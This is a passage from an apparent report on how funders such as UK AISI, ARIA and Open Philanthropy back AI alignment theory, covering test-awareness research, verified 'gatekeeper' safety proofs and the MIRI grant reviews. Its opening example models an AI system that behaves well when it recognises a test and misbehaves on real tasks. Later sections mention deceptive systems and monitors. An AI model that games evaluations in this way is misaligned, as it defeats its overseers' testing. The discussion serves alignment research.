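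A small invented example shows how. Suppose a company gives an AI system 110 tasks, and the first 10 are tests in which the company would catch any misbehaviour. The system gains 1 unit whenever it misbehaves on a real task and loses 20 whenever the company catches it. If it remembers its earlier tasks and knows how many tests there are, it can behave well for the first 10 tasks and misbehave on the next 100. If the company erases its memory after each task, it can't keep count. Any task then has a 1 in 11 chance of being a test, and misbehaving brings an average of

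(10 × 1 − 1 × 20) / 11 ≈ −0.9 units.

The system now does better by behaving well every time.

This works only if the tests look like real work. Suppose the system recognises 9 of the 10 tests and mistakes 10 of the 100 real tasks for tests. That leaves 91 tasks that look real to it, including one test. By misbehaving on all 91, it would gain 90 units and lose 20, so the company would have to raise the penalty above 90 to deter it. A theorist can calculate that penalty, but somebody has to measure how often the system recognises a test.

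### A team that measures test awareness

The ELLIS Institute's project should provide measurements of that kind. ELLIS Institute (2026) announced that its three group leaders in Tübingen would study *test awareness*, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, and look for ways to reduce it. They promised free benchmarks, datasets, methods for probing models, recipes for deliberately training models to show test awareness, and code for steering models away from it.

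These deliverables fit the fund's criteria with hardly any adjustment. A benchmark is tangible, other researchers can use it immediately, and the team can finish one by a given month. The announcement includes "conceptual frameworks", but the project doesn't depend on them.

The UK government department that runs UK AISI is paying five researchers to work on this full-time for two years, despite the advice that projects funded directly by UK AISI should last 4 to 6 months. A theorist who decided not to apply because of that advice may have given up too soon.

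### A model of misalignment, and the data behind preferences

Van Roy's award is the clearest example of pure theory among the eight. His project, "A Mathematical Model of Misalignment", will formulate a general model of how training can produce a misaligned AI system that poses catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, which mentions no experiment.

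A theorist can always write down a model by the deadline, whereas a project that promises a proof may end with nothing to show. The risk for a project like this is that the model will be uninformative. If it assumes that training gives the system a hidden goal, for example, it will predict misalignment without explaining it. A better model would start from ordinary facts about training and show when hidden goals appear. Milestone reports can establish that Van Roy has finished a model, but researchers may need years to find out whether it is a good one.

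Duchi leads the other Stanford project, "(Mis)aligned Preferences", with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari. They will study what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. It is unclear from the short description how far they will rely on theorems, but statisticians often treat this question mathematically.

More data of the wrong kind may not help. Companies often train models on people's choices between two answers. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 prefer answer A by 1 unit each, while the other 40 prefer B by 5 units each. A wins the vote, although B would do the group more good (200 units against 60). Another million votes from similar people would give the same misleading result, because a vote doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. The company would have to collect something else, such as how long people would wait for the answer they prefer. A theorem can show that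 a certain kind of data will never be enough, and a company would want to know that before paying for it.

### Projects between theory and experiment

Silverstein and Ganguli start with mathematics and plan to test it on real training runs. An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model during training, and with today's optimisers it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent. Ordinary training is like a ball that rolls downhill, loses energy to friction and comes to rest in a valley. In Energy Conserving Descent, the ball keeps its energy and continues to move, and its behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test whether the method still works at a meaningful scale, and whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions when misaligned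 ones are simpler. A project like this could also have met NSF's demand for validation.

UK AISI asked for ways to estimate failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests, which was one of its more mathematical requests. Jiang will work on this by adapting statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events. Kong will test whether a statistical approach to further training can correct a model that has learned to cheat at its task.

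LawZero, the non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The design resembles the provers and verifiers of complexity theory, but UK AISI describes a system to be built and doesn't mention proving anything about it. Bengio was also on the fund's advisory board. UK AISI had said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but it didn't explain in its announcement how it handled this one.

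The award announcements describe plans and report no results, as expected for grants that had just begun. The fund's home page also listed no findings in August 2026.

### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 UK AISI and the government both promised a second round for that summer, and in March UK AISI still expected applications to reopen then. By August UK AISI had changed the notice on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, to say that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer further academic grants. It gave no reason and named no new scheme.

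Staff departures may be part of the explanation. Irving resigned to return to California and start what became Resolution. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) gave family reasons for the move and did not mention the fund's future. Others from the alignment team went with him, including Alex Holness-Tofts, who had led the fund's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. The fund relied on in-house researchers to shortlist proposals and help improve them, so it would have been hard to repeat without these people. UK AISI still has an alignment team. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* advertised for someone to lead its work on "Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations".

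Another possibility is that the money had run out. In February UK AISI and the government described the £27 million as "available" for alignment research. By August the home page said that over £27 million had been "awarded" in the first round, to over 60 projects. If the later wording is right, the average award was about £450,000, and little or nothing was left for a second round without new contributions. If the first 60 projects shared only the original £15 million, the average was about £250,000, and £12 million should have remained. Both averages are approximate because the totals may include cloud credits or venture capital. Resolution and MATS give the fund's size as £30 million, which may be rounded.

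Theorists who had hoped to apply in the second round may find more money at Resolution, but as employees rather than grant recipients. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution reports a grant more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, and it is hiring theorists. A job there would not suit a professor who wants to keep her post and spend a year on one problem. Resolution says it may later explore passing money on to other organisations. It does not currently plan to hire people early enough in their careers to need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledges that recruiting experienced researchers could leave early-career researchers with fewer opportunities elsewhere.

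## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and its funding of mathematics

ARIA helped pay for the Alignment Project, but it had opened its own call for theory more than a year earlier, under its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. At ARIA, a programme director publishes a "thesis" explaining the programme's purpose and then selects the projects. The first director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as davidad. He recruited mathematicians first because most of his plan depended on formal languages that did not exist yet.

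### Checking an AI system against a model of the world

Like NSF and UK AISI, Dalrymple thought tests could not give enough assurance. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe outcome would stay below a stated threshold in every one of a possibly infinite family of conditions. The proof would cover one finished system in one setting, whereas UK AISI wanted proofs about training methods in the limit.

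Such a proof needs three things:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and of how they respond to what it does.
- A *specification* states which outcomes are unacceptable and how unlikely they have to be.
- A *verifier* is a program that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Here is a small invented example. A neural network decides each hour how much electricity to buy for a hospital's battery, which holds 10 units and starts the day with at least 3. According to the world model, the hospital uses at most 3 units in an ordinary hour, and the chance of it using more in any given hour is at most 1 in 100,000. The specification is that the battery must have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of running short during the day. An AI system searching for a proof might offer this one:

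1. If the battery ends an hour with less than 3 units, the network always buys enough to bring it back to 3.
2. The battery can therefore run short only in an hour when the hospital uses more than 3 units.
3. The chance of at least one such hour in a day is at most 24 × 1/100,000, or about 1 in 4,200.

The verifier has to confirm the first step for every level of charge between 0 and 3, which could be difficult for a large network. The remaining steps are arithmetic. The proof works for any pattern of ordinary demand because it uses only the upper limit. Dalrymple wanted world models in general to allow for this kind of ignorance.

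Nobody has to trust the AI system that found the proof, because it supplies a *proof certificate*, a proof with enough detail for a simple program, the verifier, to check. A deceptive system could waste time with bad certificates, but it couldn't get an unsafe network approved unless the verifier had a bug. Dalrymple therefore wanted the verifier to be simple enough for people to prove correct.

Safety specifications would usually be harder to write than the one for the battery. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To use this specification, engineers need a formula for "harmed" and a model of what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

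Dalrymple called the arrangement a "gatekeeper". His most ambitious hope was that governments and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they would have reason to agree if the work took less than 15 years and safeguarded systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI during that time.

### What ARIA wanted from theorists

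The original programme had three technical areas (TAs). In TA1, researchers would create the languages, the verifier and an interface for people. In TA2, they would train AI systems to write world models, find proofs and produce controllers that a verifier could check. In TA3, they would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials.

ARIA's theory call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), covered TA1.1, a part of the programme's first area. ARIA funded this mathematical work first because most of the programme's thesis depended on whether theorists could make progress. It set aside up to £3.5 million for the first year and an estimated £1.9 million for a second, together only about 9% of the programme's budget.

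The theorists were to jointly produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. Scientists already have many modelling languages, but these don't combine easily. For example, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, but an epidemiologist may use differential equations while a grid operator uses something else. ARIA hoped the result would be as widely useful as Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of the database language SQL.

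Applicants had nearly seven weeks to submit a full proposal, with no short first stage. They had to do four things:

- define their problem with several formal criteria, of a kind that a proof assistant such as Lean could in principle express;
- show which of those criteria earlier work failed to meet;
- explain how the project differed from what they would have done without ARIA's money;
- compare two or three possible approaches.

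ARIA expected applicants' success criteria to be theoretical, and gave the example of proving three properties of a mathematical construction. It did not ask applicants to validate anything on a real system. It also did not want proposals to build software, except for purposes such as experimental mathematics or a quick demonstration of an idea. A theorist who would have struggled with NSF's validation rule could have met these requirements with mathematics alone.

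The demand for formal criteria was strict in a different way. A theorist had to know what a solution would look like before finding one, which is hard for people in agent foundations. But if the original problem turned out to be badly posed or too hard, the theorist could discuss a new one with the programme director. Dalrymple expected that researchers might sensibly change problems every few months. Under the Alignment Project's milestones, a theorist whose problem had failed in this way would have been less certain to receive the rest of the grant.

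Grants ran only until September 2025. ARIA planned to tell applicants the result on 10 July 2024 and sign agreements within eight weeks, so a project could last a little over a year at most, which is very little time for pure mathematics. ARIA planned to decide in March 2025 whether to fund a second year, when some projects would be about six months old, and existing grantees would have to reapply and compete with new applicants.

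ARIA also planned to judge theorists partly by how useful they were to one another. It would use a confidential survey, twice a year, on whether others in the programme were using each theorist's results and how well each theorist collaborated. ARIA described this as a way to approximate each person's *Shapley value*, which in game theory is the amount a member adds to a group, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. If two theorists' results are worth nothing separately and 10 units together, each theorist has a Shapley value of 5. The measure suits a programme that needs one coherent language, but a theorist with a deep result that nobody else could use would probably score badly.

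### How the programme director chose

ARIA judged every proposal on five criteria: it had to be worth attempting, different from existing work, well defined, responsible, and from people with a real motivation to solve the problem. Applicants outside the UK also had to show a benefit to the UK. ARIA expected proposals to "spike", or be very strong on some criteria and weaker on others. This is nearly the opposite of the Alignment Project's rule that proposals must pass every criterion, and it gives ambitious theory a better chance.

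Dalrymple, the programme director, ran the review and selected the projects, with advice from expert reviewers inside and outside ARIA. He could question shortlisted applicants himself and would negotiate milestones and budgets with the winners. He had to justify his recommendations within ARIA and withdraw from any decision in which he had a conflict of interest. Because he was choosing a portfolio, he could select a proposal that filled a gap or reject one that overlapped with another.

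This helped theorists because the person choosing knew what the programme needed the mathematics for, so applicants did not have to persuade a panel of engineers that an abstract definition would eventually matter. But it also made the programme depend heavily on one person's judgement about which mathematics was promising. About half of the winning projects draw on category theory, which also featured prominently in ARIA's list of welcome approaches. ARIA said it didn't mean the list to discourage other applicants, and category theorists may have applied in larger numbers.

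### Three of the 22 awards

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 theory awards but made 22, all of which it describes on its *Safeguarded AI* page for the theory teams. If it kept to the planned £3.5 million, the average award was about £160,000.

David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK leads a project on "double categorical systems theory". Category theorists study mathematical structures through the maps between them and how those maps combine, so their subject is a likely source of rules for joining models. In the battery example, the proof assumes that the hospital rarely uses more than 3 units an hour. If another team models the hospital and proves this, an engineer should be able to join the two models and their proofs without starting again. In April 2026 Myers and Matteo Capucci, who leads another of the funded projects, published a paper on combining stability proofs by this kind of "assume-guarantee"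 reasoning.

Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham works on certificates for systems that involve chance. One such certificate is a score, called a supermartingale, that is never negative, is at least 1 whenever the system is in an unsafe state, and on average never rises from one step to the next. If the score starts at 0.001, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most 0.001. An AI system can take on the difficult task of finding the score, and a verifier then has to check only those three properties. Giacobbe's project extends the method to more complicated requirements, which could include a rule that a pump must eventually stop whenever an alarm sounds.

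Vanessa Kosoy of the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) led "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", probably the award closest to alignment theory. ARIA's description mentions AI systems that may match or exceed human intelligence. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* introduces Kosoy's agenda with questions such as what it means to have goals, which are easy to discuss but intractable while they remain imprecise.

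Part of Kosoy's project was about learning when no available hypothesis describes the whole world. The usual theorems about Bayesian learners assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is completely true, which is unrealistic in a world this complicated. Her "infra-Bayesian" approach allows partial hypotheses, so a learner might believe that a machine always prints an even number but have no view about which one. The learner then plans for the worst case that its hypothesis allows. The project sought bounds on *regret*, the gap between the reward a learner gets and the reward it could have got if it had known the right hypothesis from the start.

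### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025 ARIA was about to award £18 million to a single non-profit for the whole of TA2, but it cancelled the competition. It had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November. AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities that TA2 was supposed to develop. He had told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed. A funder that gives its directors this much freedom can drop a plan as soon as it looks obsolete.

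ARIA widened TA1 at the same time. Dalrymple had designed TA1 for the control of physical systems, but now wanted its tools to help people verify software and hardware, audit groups of AI agents and work with knowledge that is less formal. He later became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the beginning, took over as director.

ARIA then dropped the second phase of TA3. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, an estimated two to four groups would have received significant funding in that phase to apply the tools in their own fields. ARIA explained that it had assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had disproved this. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can get equally powerful AI without one.

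In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reported that the £18 million had moved to TA1. She also thought that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page lists a £20 million cybersecurity call, and according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page, each "Blue Team" can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million. One team could therefore receive as much as ARIA had budgeted for the first year of theory.

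| Area in 2024 | Purpose | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 | Theory | 15 of 22 projects active |
| Rest of TA1 | Software and interfaces | Wider scope and more money |
| TA2 | Machine learning | Cancelled |
| TA3 | Applications, mainly physical systems | Renamed TA2, with cybersecurity first |

These changes did little harm to theoretical research. ARIA did not change the theorists' contracts, funding or objectives, and Ammann's thesis still relies on category theory as the foundation for the common language. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists seven of the 22 funded projects as closed, including Kosoy's, without giving reasons. ARIA had marked the same seven as closed before it announced the change of direction, so the change was probably not the cause. More likely, their first grants ended on schedule and ARIA didn't renew them, since it had always planned to spend less in the second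 year.

ARIA's reason for cancelling TA2 is also an argument for some kinds of theory. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which the theorists' languages are supposed to express.

### Whether anyone can write the model

The main objection to the programme is that nobody can write an adequate world model or specification for an open-ended setting. Even the battery proof depends completely on the figure of 1 in 100,000. If a heatwave raises the chance of very high demand to 1 in 1,000 an hour, the chance of running short each day could reach 2.4%, 24 times the limit. Engineers can correct a figure like that. But to prove that an AI assistant is harmless when it answers questions from anybody about anything, they would need a model of what millions of people might do with its answers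 and a definition of harm that covers all of it.

Omissions from the world model are more dangerous when the system is capable. If the battery's world model leaves out the rest of the hospital, the network could satisfy the specification by taking electricity from an operating theatre.

Dalrymple anticipated the objection and designed TA1 to answer it. He agreed that people could not model the whole world by hand, so AI systems would help experts build models piece by piece, in a language flexible enough for any field, and people would audit the results. Where the experts were unsure, the world model would include every possibility they considered plausible, and the guarantee would have to hold for all of them. Monitors would watch for data that didn't fit the model, and a simpler backup controller could take over if necessary.

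Allowing for more possibilities makes a guarantee harder to give. If the hospital might use 5 units in an ordinary hour, the network can keep 5 in reserve. But if it might use 12, no controller can give the guarantee, because the battery holds only 10. In an open-ended setting, a model broad enough to be true might rule out every useful system. Monitoring helps if the first event outside the model is survivable. Building the models can also be slow, even for a relatively narrow subject such as supply chains. One TA3 team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical industry as part of its work on modelling them.

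Dalrymple's most convincing answer was to choose easier settings for early demonstrations, in fields that scientists already understood in principle and where small errors would not make prediction hopeless. This is sensible engineering, but it means accepting much of the objection. It also leaves open-ended uses of AI unprotected unless developers agree to avoid them, and ARIA now considers such an agreement less likely. ARIA's most ambitious long-term goal in the 2024 call was itself extremely open-ended, since it was a combined model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe.

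Cybersecurity is a favourable place to try the approach, because a program's behaviour can be defined much more exactly than a hospital's. In an earlier programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. If ARIA's teams can do this more cheaply and for larger systems, they will have shown that AI can make proofs practical at scale. Their success would be much weaker evidence that anyone can model an open-ended setting, which the cancelled phase of TA3 would have tested better. Ammann still hopes to extend the approach to physical systems and scientific models, but she suggests that for subjects such as climate and ecology, researchers may have to verify consistency rather than correctness.

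## How Open Philanthropy judged grants for alignment theory

Seven years before it helped to pay for NSF's programme, Open Philanthropy was already deciding whether to fund alignment theory. It left a detailed record of its decisions on grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studied the mathematics of idealised agents. Most of the foundation's technical advisers doubted that this research would do much to make AI safer, but the foundation still gave MIRI $14.6 million in general support over four grants.

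| Grant | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Chose a figure to signal its attitude |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Aimed for about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500, including an addition that November | 2 years | Averaged a committee's votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Averaged a committee's votes |

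### The 2016 review

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and spent years writing about the dangers of advanced AI before it turned to full-time technical research in 2013. It worked outside universities, on problems that often didn't belong to any academic subfield, so few people were clearly qualified to assess its work. Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy first asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, to judge what MIRI's next hire might produce.

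Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei did the internal reviews between them. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student did the external reviews. Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The fifth result was confidential and not yet written up, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

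Four of the five results were about *logical uncertainty*, or how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to check. For example, the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is 7 has a probability of either 0 or 1 in standard probability theory, because the digit follows from the definition of π. Someone who can't compute the digit would do better to assign the claim a probability of 1/10.

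The remaining paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. By Gödel's theorems, a sufficiently rich logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so it is hard for a program to verify a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Fallenstein and Kumar used a countdown, in which a program that can approve *n* generations of successors starts from slightly stronger assumptions than one that can approve *n* − 1. They implemented this in a proof assistant but had not yet tried it on a real self-updating program.

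Open Philanthropy published reviews of three of the papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The external reviewers estimated how hard the work would be to reproduce, and the advisers compared its promise with that of other safety research.

| Paper | Difficulty, according to external reviewers | Promise for safety, according to advisers |
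|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | About 20 people in the world could start at once | One said "fairly typical", another "less promising than usual" |
| *Inductive Coherence* | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | One said a day or two for a good graduate student; another said weeks for an expert, and longer to write up correctly | "No special claim to relevance" or "less promising than usual" |

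Many of the criticisms concerned guarantees that hold only in the limit. The method in *Inductive Coherence* refines its probabilities as a number *n* increases, but its running time is doubly exponential in *n*. If it takes 2^(2^*n*) steps, then *n* = 5 needs about 4 billion and *n* = 6 about 18 billion billion. One adviser pointed out that the guarantee allows a system to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computing power. An external reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* found it "self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power in research on what to do when computing power is limited.

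Open Philanthropy called the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall, with the notable exception of Fallenstein and Kumar's. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems all use deep learning, so the advisers seem to have considered the right scenario.

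### Why it gave money anyway

The foundation turned down the $3 million grant but thought $500,000 was better than nothing, partly because it was unsure of its own review. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. If he was right, the money could do a lot of good, because conventional funders were unlikely to provide it.

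Other reasons for supporting MIRI had little to do with the theorems. MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI the right values since at least 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. The foundation believed MIRI shared its values, increased the number of people working on AI risk, and thought about the problem in an unusual way. It also felt it owed MIRI's staff something for the large amount of time they had spent on the review. But it worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had put some mainstream AI researchers off the subject.

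The foundation could have defended any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose the figure it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude", knowing that other donors would read the grant as an endorsement. The grant was about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, and MIRI (2016) said it was the largest the organization had ever received.

In 2017, Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that this kind of theory would significantly help people build safe AI, if it matured and researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered the figure to 10% for grantmaking because other approaches might make the theory unnecessary. He still wanted some of the work funded. He wanted it to continue on a scale that would let the foundation find out if he had underestimated it, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

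This argument relies on the *value of information*, the benefit of learning something that could change a later decision. It works only if the foundation can recognise favourable evidence. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research. That case could rest on an argument for the theory that was easier to evaluate, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other kind of benefit.

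### What MIRI said about the reviews

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, accepted many of the detailed criticisms. He replied to the point about running time that the established mathematical ideals of learning can't be computed at all, so a doubly exponential algorithm was progress by comparison. Soares (2016) also argued in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that the two public papers on logical uncertainty were interesting mainly for how they fitted together.

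*Inductive Coherence* is about assigning probabilities that respect logical relations. For example, the probabilities of claims known to be mutually exclusive can't add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* is about learning from patterns, such as the fact that 3 and 5 turn up about equally often among the digits of π. Simple methods for one interfered with simple methods for the other, and MIRI's confidential fifth result came from trying to combine them. Soares had thought of the two papers as one result, but the foundation sent them out separately. One adviser noticed that the tension between them might be the interesting part.

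Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, objected more generally to judging the work by its difficulty. He expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores that would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem. His example was an AI that has no incentive either to press its own off switch or to stop people from pressing it. The first mathematical proposal for this failed completely, but he still counted it as progress because it turned a joke about off switches into a problem people could work on. He may well be right about good definitions, but trivial ideas also look obvious, and his argument doesn't help a funder tell them from good ones.

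Soares had sent the foundation his predictions before the reviews began. He put a 60% chance on an external reviewer finding *Inductive Coherence* "meh", and 20% each on good and bad. He was less accurate about the other two papers. He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10% chance of a good external review, but it received the most favorable one. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect, but a reviewer found gaps in its main proof and MIRI had to post clarifications.

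MIRI predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, Open Philanthropy should have learned very little from the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative to asking experts.

The deeper disagreement was about how much the research would help, which checking proofs could not settle. Soares agreed with the advisers that people would probably build advanced AI without a principled understanding of how it reasoned. But he thought this would make the AI much harder to align than the advisers thought it would, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Probability theory had helped engineers design and analyse learning systems, and he expected a theory of logical uncertainty to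 help in a similar way. Dewey was doubtful because he hadn't found a case where a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system.

### Logical induction and the 2017 grant

MIRI published its fifth result, *logical induction*, in September 2016. Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a betting market where a ticket pays $1 if a mathematical claim turns out to be true. The prices count as reasonable if no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

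This one condition covers both properties MIRI had struggled to combine. Suppose the ten tickets for a distant digit of π, one for each value from 0 to 9, cost $1.20 in total. A trader who sells one of each will pay out $1 and keep 20 cents. If this mispricing continues for digit after digit, the trader's profits have no limit, so reasonable prices can't keep adding up to $1.20. They also can't stay at 30 cents for "the digit is 7" if only a tenth of the digits are 7s, because a trader could keep selling those tickets for an average profit of 20 cents each. The guarantee is still asymptotic, and the algorithm that achieves it is far too slow to use.

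Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI a grant seven and a half times the size of its first, largely because of a single review of MIRI's work on logical induction. According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewer was a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety, and was very positive about the work. The foundation hadn't previously found anyone with those qualifications who was comparably excited about MIRI's research. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now had a much more robust case that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it was less worried that people would read too much into a large one.

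One enthusiastic reviewer can matter a great deal to a funder looking for rare successes. Suppose nine reviewers each give a project a 0.5% chance of an enormous payoff and the tenth gives it 20%. If the foundation trusts all ten equally, it can use their average, about 2.5%. The project's expected value is then five times what it would be if the tenth reviewer agreed with the rest, even though nine of the ten think it will almost certainly fail.

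The weakness of this reasoning is that a funder who asks enough experts will usually find one who is enthusiastic. If each expert has a 10% chance of loving a mediocre result, the chance that at least one of 12 will love it is 72%. Open Philanthropy's strict description of the reviewer makes luck a less likely explanation, and the foundation said it wouldn't generally make a comparable grant on such a review alone. But it hasn't published the review, so outsiders can't tell how much of the enthusiasm was about safety and how much was about elegant mathematics.

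The 2017 grant was for general support, like the others, and MIRI expected to spend most of it on salaries. MIRI did not have to promise a particular theorem, and its researchers could drop a problem that was not yielding results. That flexibility suits theoretical research, but it meant the foundation was relying mainly on MIRI's judgement about what to work on, which the foundation's advisers had just questioned.

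### How a committee set the later grants

For the next two grants, the foundation had a small committee of its own staff and trusted outside advisers decide the amounts. Members read material from several organisations, discussed it, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option to save some of it. The foundation then averaged the votes.

*Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that Open Philanthropy chose to average members' proposed amounts, rather than decide by majority or consensus, to leave room for individual judgement. If four members would give an organisation $2 million and a fifth would give it $12 million, the average is $4 million. A majority vote would probably produce $2 million, and the fifth member's opinion would have no effect.

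The committee also made it harder for outsiders to learn why MIRI received a particular sum. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* says the foundation saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Open Philanthropy repeated this for the 2020 grant, which was more than half of its total general support for MIRI. The committee's discussions may have produced the stronger case Open Philanthropy had asked for in 2016, but Open Philanthropy didn't publish one with either grant.

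The foundation's share of MIRI's funding also rose. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) says that any further increase would depend partly on MIRI raising enough elsewhere to keep the foundation's share at half or less. Three years later, MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. That included $1.46 million from a new partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later decided against the partnership, and other funders supplied the money. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* records the remaining $6,243,750.

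### Objections to the process

Critics complained that the foundation had explained a $500,000 grant at length and then justified a $3.75 million one in a few paragraphs. An academic who studies how funders choose research asked for the reasoning behind the 2017 review, and the foundation replied that it did not have permission to share that reasoning. The academic also thought a panel of experts should have assessed MIRI's methods and publication record, preferably after an open call. A panel would have made the decision easier to defend, but the foundation had consulted something like one in 2016, and most of its members were unimpressed. Following the majority would probably have ended MIRI's funding.

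More recently, other critics have argued that AI safety funders should publish scored criteria, as many public grant programmes do. Scores would at least have shown how much of MIRI's money was for its theorems and how much was for its early warnings about AI. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its process was informal. It said it wasn't providing as much oversight as it ideally wanted for its largest grantees in the effective altruism community, and that individual donors sometimes assumed its investigations had been deeper than they were.

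The reviewers' independence is a harder problem, because the people who understood MIRI's work best were its collaborators or competitors. Christiano had worked with MIRI, and the foundation preferred papers by newer staff partly to avoid a conflict of interest. Critics noted that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. One adviser, asked on the review form for better approaches to the problem in *Asymptotic Convergence*, gave a list that included papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, who were both on the panel, and described it as "very biased".

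The outside professors had less at stake, but also less time and context. One of them called MIRI's researchers smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities", based partly on two or three other papers that the reviewer admitted not reading carefully. I doubt a larger panel of such reviewers would have done much better.

### What came afterwards

Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two specialist teams. It has continued to fund theorists, including Aaronson and Resolution, and it gave the Alignment Research Center $1.25 million in November 2022. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

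Some of the theory has received public funding instead. Vanessa Kosoy, one of ARIA's theory grantees, wrote one of the five results in the 2016 review, an unfinished draft on estimating the answers to hard computations. The reviewers disagreed sharply about the draft.

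## What philanthropic calls for proposals said about theory

Open Philanthropy decided on its grants to MIRI through its own investigations and a committee, so they are hard to compare with grants awarded through NSF's or UK AISI's competitions. Philanthropic funders have also run open calls, and MIRI won money in one before Open Philanthropy first supported it.

### Rockets and toy models

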